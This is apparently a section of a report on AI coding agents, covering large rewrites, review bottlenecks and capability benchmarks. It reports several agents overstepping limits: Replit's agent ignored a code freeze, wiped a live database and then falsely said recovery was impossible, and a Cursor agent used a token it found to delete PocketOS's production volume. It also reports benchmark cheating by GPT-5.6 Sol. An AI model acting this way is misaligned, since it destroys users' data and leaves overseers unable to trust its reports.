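In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley also disputes Sumner's statement that the team had been testing the Zig version with random inputs. The objection to the test suite is a good one if the aim is bug-free code. But the rewrite had the narrower aim of preserving what Bun already did, and a large test suite is much better evidence of that. Even so, no test caught the 19 regressions before the merge.

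The first stable release came on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) argues that the reported cost of $165,000 in model use leaves out a lot of later work. Open pull requests from the project's bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days in July. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists several missed release dates and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests. But the team didn't spend all 14 weeks checking the translation. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) describes many new features and more than 2,900 fixed issues, some of them from before the rewrite. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 fixes in October. Neither total separates faults in the translation from old bugs.

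The Rust version has held up in use. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June 17, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. Trigger.dev, a company outside Anthropic, now runs its customers' background tasks on Bun 1.4.4 (Allam, 2026, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*).

### GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot agent

GitHub carried out a similar translation more gradually. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes moving the software that runs Copilot's agent sessions, tools and model calls from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub is an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. The work took about 14.5 weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that it required around $120,000 in model use and roughly three weeks of Toub's own time.

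Bun's agents replaced the whole program at once, whereas each pull request at GitHub replaced one component in the main code. The remaining TypeScript could call the new Rust parts, so the product kept working and the team shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. If a release had a problem, engineers had only a few recent replacements to investigate. Users were running each new part while most of the old program was still in place, which gave GitHub a check that Bun lacked before its merge.

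The project also relied on automated tests and human review. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, an average of more than 6,000 lines of new code each. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. Jovanović also corrects GitHub's claim that "just one engineer" and a team of agents did the work, since Toub's colleagues reviewed the code and built the connections to other programming languages.

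In both rewrites, the old program served as a test oracle. Engineer's Codex considers rewrites especially suitable for agents for this reason, but warns that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour. The two cases are strong evidence that agents can complete very large changes when they have such an oracle, but much weaker evidence about new features such as the shop's discount, where there was no earlier program to check the rule about sale items against.

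### Agent-written code in everyday development

A Place for Mom, a company that helps families find care for older relatives, has used agents to write the code for its platform, Grace, from the start. Grace has been in production since November 2025. AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, reports that the team opened 3,478 pull requests over ten months and merged 2,822 (81%). Each agent worked in its own copy of the code, and several agents reviewed the changes in a ten-stage process.

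Merging more than nine changes a day for ten months shows that a company can work this way on a live product. The merge rate doesn't show how good the changes were, because lax reviewers would also approve most of them, and AAIF gives no figures for defects or outages. It also doesn't show whether engineers understand the code. Austin Brown, a principal engineer at the company, says they can now ship in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand the code well enough to repair it at 2 a.m., a problem Brown calls "comprehension debt".

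Microsoft ran a comparable ten-month trial on a much older and more closely examined project, the core of its .NET programming platform. Maintainers merged 535 (61%) of the Copilot agent's 878 pull requests, and people remained responsible for the code. The lower rate could reflect stricter reviewers or harder tasks as easily as weaker agents.

Some companies have gone further and let AI approve some code changes on its own. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves over 19% of the pull requests in the company's two main codebases without a human reviewer. Merged code reaches production in 12 minutes on average. Intercom argues that this approach is safe partly because changes are kept small, so engineers can quickly find and roll back a bad one. That protection is weaker for database changes such as the shop's index build.

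### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was trying out the coding agent from Replit, a service that lets people build and run applications by describing them. The agent could change both the application and its live database. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission, but nothing in the software enforced this code freeze. The agent ran a command that wiped the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

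The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", a word that many news reports repeated, but a model's later explanation of its own action is more generated text and is poor evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

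A better-documented case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the Railway account.

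The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it, so the one request deleted both. The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the agent had called an old interface that lacked the delay Railway normally applies to deletions. Railway later recovered the data and added the delay to that interface.

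Bad judgement by the agent started both incidents. Replit's agent ignored an explicit instruction, and the agent at PocketOS guessed what a deletion would affect instead of checking or asking. This resembles the guessing that Ji and colleagues observed in sandboxes, and better training may well reduce it. But neither agent could have done the damage without excessive permissions. A token limited to web addresses would have protected PocketOS from the same decision, and a separate development database would have protected Lemkin.

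Backups affected only how much damage was done. Lemkin had a working rollback and just had to try it despite what the agent told him. PocketOS had no recent backup outside the deleted volume and needed Railway's help to recover. Companies can fix permissions and backups without waiting for better models, so the size of the loss doesn't measure the agent's ability.

### The Amazon outages

The causes of two sets of outages at Amazon are more disputed. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at AWS, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

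Amazon replied that the cause was user error: access controls gave an engineer broader permissions than expected. It said the interruption affected only a tool for viewing costs, in one of its regions in China, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also denied the newspaper's report that a second AI-related incident had affected AWS. After the interruption, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

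The two accounts of the December interruption are largely compatible. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same damage, but an engineer doing the task by hand might not have chosen to delete the environment. Outsiders can't judge Kiro's part in the interruption without knowing what it had been asked to do and what it could see, and neither account settles this.

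In March 2026 Amazon's online shop had several outages, including one of about six hours. The *Financial Times* reported on an internal briefing note that listed changes made with generative AI among the factors in a recent run of incidents. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. If Amazon's account is correct, no agent acted in production, and an engineer who read the wiki page directly could have made the same mistake. A count of "AI-related outages" could still include both this incident and the Kiro one.

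### Attribution and missing denominators

People can easily see a common cause in a run of outages like the one in November 2026. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organizations are hurrying to patch security flaws that AI has discovered, and hurried patches can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. Even in that case, AI found the flaws, which is different from an agent deploying software badly.

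Attribution also gets harder as agents do more of the work. Intercom says agents drive over 93% of its pull requests. If agents' changes there were as safe as people's, agents would still be involved in about 93% of the changes that cause problems. The number of outages "involving AI" could therefore rise simply because AI is involved in more changes.

People also delete databases by mistake. In January 2017 a GitLab engineer trying to repair a database copy late at night ran the deletion command on the main server instead. Several of the company's backup methods turned out not to be working, and GitLab permanently lost about six hours of data. Both this incident and the one at PocketOS involved a wrong belief about what the command would affect, enough access to carry it out, and backups that failed when needed.

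A single well-documented case can show that an outcome is possible and how it happened. Bun's rewrite refutes the claim that agents can't make very large changes that keep working in production. PocketOS's account shows how a stray token led to the loss of a database, and other companies can guard against the same failure without knowing how often agents cause it.

Case reports can't show how often agents fail compared with people. That comparison requires the number of operations and failures for each group, on similar tasks with similar permissions. A single accidental deletion would be alarming if it happened in a thousand database changes, but if it happened in ten million, agents might be safer than engineers. Sandboxed benchmarks count every attempt, but they put no real customers or data at risk.

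The published cases are not a representative sample either. Companies that sell AI wrote up the two large rewrites, and the people affected by the two deletions made them public. An agent that completes a routine release without problems rarely makes the news, and companies have little reason to publish their small failures.

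## Company data and surveys on where software delivery slows

After companies adopt coding agents, their engineers write far more code but finish only a little more work, and much of the extra code waits for a human reviewer. Three studies from 2026 measured this on public GitHub projects, at 655 firms and inside a single company. They give good evidence of where work slows down but much weaker evidence of why, because a queue for human review would form whether agents were bad reviewers or just lacked permission to approve changes.

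### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using their public activity and Microsoft's internal records of Copilot use. They compared autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, with two kinds of agents. Interactive agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task and return a pull request.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier, then compared how their output changed over 30 weeks. Taking the comparison group from the previous year reduces the risk that its members were already using AI privately.

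Autocomplete raised weekly commits by 36%, interactive agents by 109% and autonomous agents by 34%, or about 180% in total. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and 20% with interactive agents, or about 30% in total. The researchers didn't estimate the effect of autonomous agents on releases because these agents can't publish them. Leaving autonomous agents out of the commit total as well, commits rose by 145% and releases by 30%, which is still a large gap.

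Developers may adopt a new tool just as a busy period begins, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a rise of about 23%. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the increase seen with agents, but not most of it.

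The number of releases is also a crude measure of finished work, because a project that releases monthly will publish twelve versions a year even if each one contains three times as many improvements. Most developers in the study had published no releases in the weeks before they adopted a tool, so the release figures come from a minority of them. The effect on releases was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex.

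Some of the extra work reaches the public. Before agents became common, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month, and in April 2026 about 100,000 did. But total use of each month's new apps did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The researchers can't tell whether the added apps are poor or people just haven't found them.

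### The elasticity of substitution

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort. For example, turning commits into a pull request takes some integration and checking. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one of these inputs can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. Above one, a large enough supply of either input can largely replace the other.

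The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(θA⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ is the weight on the previous stage's output. With equal weights (θ = 0.5), doubling that output raises the next stage's output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. The researchers' own estimate of θ is 0.75, which gives 43% and 59%.

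The loss repeats at every stage. The values in the table's model column come from applying the formula five times with θ = 0.75, starting from the measured effect of autocomplete on lines of code.

| Outcome | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
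| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The model fits autocomplete fairly well, but Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to match those same five results, so the fit is weak support for the theory. The interactive agents are a better test. With these parameters, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, but interactive agents raised them by about 20%. The researchers infer that agents also help at later stages, so the limit for autocomplete does not apply to them. The researchers expect the gap between writing and releasing to narrow as tools take over more of those stages.

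The study's low elasticity of 0.25 means that writing more code can't make up for a lack of checking, whoever does the checking. The abstract describes the figure as the elasticity between AI and human effort, which makes it sound like a measure of how well AI can replace people. But in the study's model, the effort at each stage can come from a person, an AI tool or both, so the figure doesn't show whether an agent could check the code.

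The researchers acknowledge that their model also holds effort at later stages fixed. In practice, developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

### Longer reviews at 655 firms

The Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this shift in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. Because firms adopted agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes the results of their November version, which covers 720,542 engineers from January 2021 to August 2026.

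| Outcome | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Issues resolved | +13.7% |

The last row is the closest to finished work, because an issue normally counts as resolved once its code is in production. The economists call this increase borderline. In their August version, with data up to March 2026, they found no significant increase and ruled out one above 12%. The newer estimate is slightly above that limit, so more of the extra code may now be reaching users. But the set of firms also changed between versions, and the difference could be due to chance.

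Firms could be resolving the same number of issues but taking on larger ones. Chen and Stratton checked for this in the August version by using machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

The average number of pull requests awaiting approval equals the number that arrive per day multiplied by the average number of days each one waits. If arrivals rise by 35.7% and the time to approval by 56.1%, the number waiting roughly doubles.

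### Explanations other than poor drafts

Chen and Stratton's August version reports that a larger share of code changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. In their model, AI can speed up writing code but also lower the quality of the drafts that reach reviewers, so each change takes more work to approve. Poor drafts would explain the extra comments and longer reviews, but much of this pattern could have other causes.

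The number of pull requests alone could cause most of the delay. Suppose the online shop's reviewers can handle ten pull requests a day and receive five. In the simplest queueing model, where pull requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, each one spends an average of 0.2 days waiting and being reviewed. If arrivals rise by 35.7%, to about 6.8 a day, the average rises by about 56%, to 0.31 days. That matches the measured increase, even though the example assumes the drafts are no worse than before. The match is partly a coincidence, because the increase depends on how busy the team already is, with busier teams seeing larger increases.

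Reviewers leave 39% more comments on each change. They may be stricter with code they know an agent wrote, or the developer who submits it may understand it less well and need more explanation. The volume of changes doesn't explain the increase, and larger changes probably don't either, because the figures imply only about 6% more lines per pull request. Company rules can also change. One engineer the economists interviewed said their employer began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages.

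Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Since there were also 35.7% more pull requests to review, review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. If these estimates are right, much of the extra time in active review is probably spent waiting for replies rather than reading code.

Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of the study, suggested several other reasons why finished work had not kept up with coding, all of which could apply even if agents wrote good code. Teams may be waiting for requirements, design decisions, testing or deployment. They may use the time they save for more thorough tests and for cleaning up old code, which doesn't show up as new features. Companies may have given agents mostly low-risk maintenance work, or the benefits may take longer to appear.

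Trellis (2026) found no significant link between AI use and requested changes in its own developers' records from February to May 2026. The average number of comments per human-reviewed pull request went from 0.89 to 0.84, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. One company with few records can't overturn a result from 655 firms, but it suggests that agents don't necessarily increase the work per review.

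### One company's target of doubling output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using data on 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The company, which the study does not name, did not limit spending on AI tools.

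The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the company announced the target, but each developer's output rose by about 12% when that person started using AI and then kept rising with use. After removing changes that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues put the gain at about 1.5 times. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at once, and they can't determine how much of it came from AI.

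The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the gain is unlikely to come from people splitting their work into more pull requests, though a public target gives them a reason to. Longer hours could account for at most a fifth of the gain.

Review changed much more than one would expect from the target. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company handled the extra load mostly with automated review.

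| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests also grew, so these shares understate the change. The number with no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for detailed review, and the extra pull requests got a quick approval or no review.

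Chen and Stratton found the opposite at the typical firm, where reviewers commented more on each change. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without much thought, but withdrew the claim after reading their results. The contrast suggests companies have some choice about whether review becomes slower or lighter.

He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and received about 9% more human comments. They did not go through more rounds of revision, although one would expect more rounds if they contained more bugs.

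### Reverts and follow-up fixes

If human reviewers had been catching serious defects that the automated ones missed, problems should have increased as human review declined. To check, he and his colleagues counted reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, and found that their share of all pull requests fell slightly. They also found that in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature.

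These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. They are also what we would expect if automated review adequately replaced much of the human review the company gave up. Chen and Stratton likewise found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

However, both measures could miss a substantial decline. About 21% of pull requests lost human review. If that doubled the risk of a revert for those changes, the company's overall revert rate would rise by only about a fifth, and an improvement elsewhere could hide the increase. The company may also have skipped human review only on its safest changes, so the results might not hold for riskier ones.

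Many defects never lead to a revert. Suppose the shop's accountants notice in March that its website has been discounting sale items twice since January. By then, other code depends on the new checkout rule, so an engineer corrects the rule instead of removing it. The study's second measure would not count this correction because it came too late, and would also exclude it if the engineer didn't write the original change. The blocked orders table from the index build would not show up either, because reverting the code does not undo the damage.

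Bug-fix pull requests per developer at the same company grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. The developers may have used agents to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that the agents had introduced, but He and colleagues had no issue records that could settle this. Jellyfish similarly found that customers that used more AI had a larger share of bug fixes but no comparable increase in reverts.

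Scientific American, however, quotes Harvey, of Google's DORA research programme, as saying that teams that use more AI are more likely to roll back changes in production. DORA relies largely on surveys, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as releasing more often. But a rollback in production is closer to what customers experience than a revert in the code. None of the three company studies measured outages or their cost, so the flat revert rate at one company is at most modest evidence that substitution is safe.

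### What developers delegate

DORA's 2025 report put AI adoption among developers at 90%, and more than 70% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey reported using AI daily, according to He et al. These developers don't necessarily hand over every kind of task to AI.

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 76% of respondents did not plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring, and 69% did not plan to use it for project planning. This fits the small role agents had in releases in Demirer and colleagues' data. But developers answered in mid-2025, before the current generation of agents, and their plans reflect trust and responsibility as much as what the tools can do. A developer might reasonably refuse to let an agent deploy code even if it could do so correctly 95% of the time.

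O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports the same shift at Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In a June 2026 talk, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said that writing code, writing tests and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) rarely slow the team down any more, but verification, code review and security do. If writing tests is no longer slow but verification still is, the difficulty may lie in deciding what to test and whether to trust the result.

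The same article discusses data on 28 million workflows from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests. Activity grew on separate branches, while throughput on the main branch stayed flat or fell. This suggests that work is piling up before it is merged. The totals don't show why, because slow or failing tests, conflicts between changes and missing approvals would all affect them in the same way.

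### What a queue for human review can show

Suppose a company requires its senior engineer to approve every change. If agents start to write three times as many changes, a queue will form for that engineer, whether another agent could review them all perfectly or would miss half of the defects. The queue's length depends on how many changes arrive, how fast the engineer works and what the rules require. We can infer from the queue that a person is still doing the reviewing, but not that an agent couldn't do it.

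All three studies describe human work as the bottleneck. The cause could be approval rules, unwritten knowledge or a real weakness in the agents. By Woodruff's account, 79.1% of the firms in the Harvard study had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing. Firms with growing queues have a strong reason to hand more of the work to these tools, so their reluctance is some evidence that they don't consider the tools good enough. They could also be wrong about that, or slow to change their rules.

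People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Woodruff concludes that a company can't quickly hire more reviewers, because newcomers lack that knowledge. An agent can read the whole codebase in minutes, but it may not learn why a team made an odd choice years ago. Demirer similarly told MIT Sloan in an interview that AI can resolve bottlenecks as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. The reviewers' familiarity with the code fits this view, but it could also be because many teams automatically assign reviews to the people who last worked on the code.

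A company can learn more by letting an agent do the work and measuring the result. Jellyfish turned on an AI reviewer for 18 of its own engineers and reports that their number of pull requests more than doubled. It also says they changed how they shipped code but didn't write more of it, so the increase doesn't mean they finished twice as much work. Nor does the count show whether the AI reviewer missed more defects than a colleague would have.

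A shrinking review queue would be equally hard to interpret, because a company can shorten review times either by giving reviewers smaller changes and better tests or by letting a model approve more changes automatically. Woodruff points out that the two look identical on a dashboard and that the pressure to choose the easier one is growing. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. The simulation assumes this speedup to estimate its effect on output, and doesn't predict whether it will happen.

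To find out whether agents could replace human reviewers, a company could randomly assign changes to AI review alone or to both AI and human review, then count the failures that reach customers over the following months. If 1% of changes caused a failure with human review and 1.5% without it, the experiment would need about 7,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could have reached that number in a little over two months. It removed human review from thousands of changes, but not at random, and the study had no data on later failures.

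## How performance has changed over time

The length of coding tasks that AI models can complete has doubled every few months since 2024. Nobody has published a long series of review or deployment scores measured under the same conditions, so it is less clear whether agents' ability to check software is following with a delay or levelling off. The nearest substitute is a benchmark of research judgement, on which the leading models have recently improved much faster than before.

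### A delay or a plateau

Percentages are a poor guide to this question because the same improvement in skill adds fewer points near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, which are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Success rates of 50%, 88% and 98% have log-odds of 0, 2 and 4.

The table compares two hypothetical cases, a delay and a plateau. In the delay, coding and checking both improve by two units with each generation of models, but checking starts two units behind. In the plateau, 40% of the checking tasks depend on facts the agent never receives, so the agent's checking score can't rise above 60%.

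| Generation | Coding | Checking, with a delay | Checking, with a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| Second | 88% | 50% | 39% |
| Third | 98% | 88% | 56% |

If checking is only delayed, it scores 38 points below coding in the first two generations and 10 points below in the third. A steady gap is therefore weak evidence of a limit, because the gap can hold steady just before it closes. If checking has plateaued, the gap is 38, 49 and then 42 points. The two cases are hard to tell apart after two generations, because a score from 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points and nobody knows the two curves in advance, but the difference is obvious by the third.

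Converting real scores to log-odds can change how they compare. On TestSuiteBench, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 12 percentage points at writing tests and 6 at writing programs. In log-odds, its leads were about 0.5 and 0.6, which are similar. METR also used percentage points when it found that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores.

### General progress in coding

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results.

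Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

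Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. According to eWeek's report on the test (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

The pace of improvement is better established than any one model's time horizon. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months before 2024 and about every three and a half months afterwards. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

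*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of SWE-bench tasks, the models' shorter time horizons under the maintainers' stricter standard may exaggerate how much worse they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop from 50 minutes to 8 would reflect a fairly small difference in ability.

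According to *METR Time Horizons*, the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI describes the index as an aggregate measure of language model capability. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months.

Given these trends, agents will probably get better at checking code too, since a model that understands code better should find more faults in it, but the trends don't show how quickly. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the agent seldom has to work out what a manager meant or which untested case might fail. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring covered the overall quality of their work.

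METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results show a gap in late 2026, but a single measurement can't show whether it was closing.

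### Code that a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, made the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether an agent's work would pass code review. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how well it meets a longer list of criteria, including readability and style.

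The standard can be strict. In one task, an agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. Users would see no difference, but the code would break if someone later changed where the function sends its output, so the solution did not meet the maintainer's criteria.

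In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Kimi K2.6, the best model with publicly available weights, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8%. Because the larger sets include the smaller ones, these figures imply rough scores for three separate groups of 50 tasks.

| Model | Easiest 50 | Middle 50 | Hardest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 55% | 13% |
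| Kimi K2.6 | 79% | 28% | 4% |

Opus 4.8 leads by 8 points on the easiest tasks, 27 on the middle ones and 10 on the hardest. Results from the hardest tasks alone might suggest that models can't write mergeable code, though they usually seem able to on the easiest.

All-or-nothing scoring can also hide progress and then exaggerate it. If a change must meet eight requirements and an agent has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, the change passes 17% of the time. The pass rate rises to 43% if the chance per requirement is 90%, and to 66% if it is 95%.

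The June scores show performance at only one point in time, and Cognition has since changed the benchmark twice. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the first revision gave zero to any run that unfairly looked up solutions online. Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0, which Epoch AI lists as a separate benchmark. A newer model's higher score on a later version would therefore not show how much models had improved.

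### Choosing and interpreting experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides comparable measurements over time for one kind of judgement. It tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each model described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code for all of them, so a model could not raise its score directly by being better at coding.

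Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt served as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the baseline attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. If the baseline attempt took 20 hours and the model took 10, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. General progress doesn't fully explain the faster doubling, because each doubling took a rise of 15.7 points on Epoch's index before December 2025 and has taken only 4.6 points since.

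The acceleration appears only in measures of efficiency. The quality of the models' final results, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no clear change of pace. Efficiency can accelerate without a similar change in quality because the last improvements usually take the most computing time, so a slightly better choice of experiments can save many hours.

Models were still worse than experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Software engineers make a similar judgement when they decide whether a canary release failed because of a real fault or ordinary variation.

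Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method and the validation data from the models on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Opus 5 was about 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with this information and about 9.5 times as efficient without it. In this small test, hiding the information lowered both models' results but did not slow the improvement from one to the other, as we would expect if the weakness were a delay. At the recent pace, losing half the multiplier is equivalent to losing about three months of progress.

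Opus 5 often checked its work on a test set it built from public data to resemble the hidden data it expected. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Four problems are too few for a firm conclusion, and even the drops were not statistically significant.

The study also measured how well models predict an experiment's score before anyone runs it, much as a reviewer predicts what code will do by reading it. This ability has improved more slowly. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the error from using the previous score as the prediction and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

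All eight problems had quick, precise scoring, except in the experiment that hid it. Code review often lacks such feedback even after the work is finished, so the three-month doubling time may not apply to it.

### Reliability

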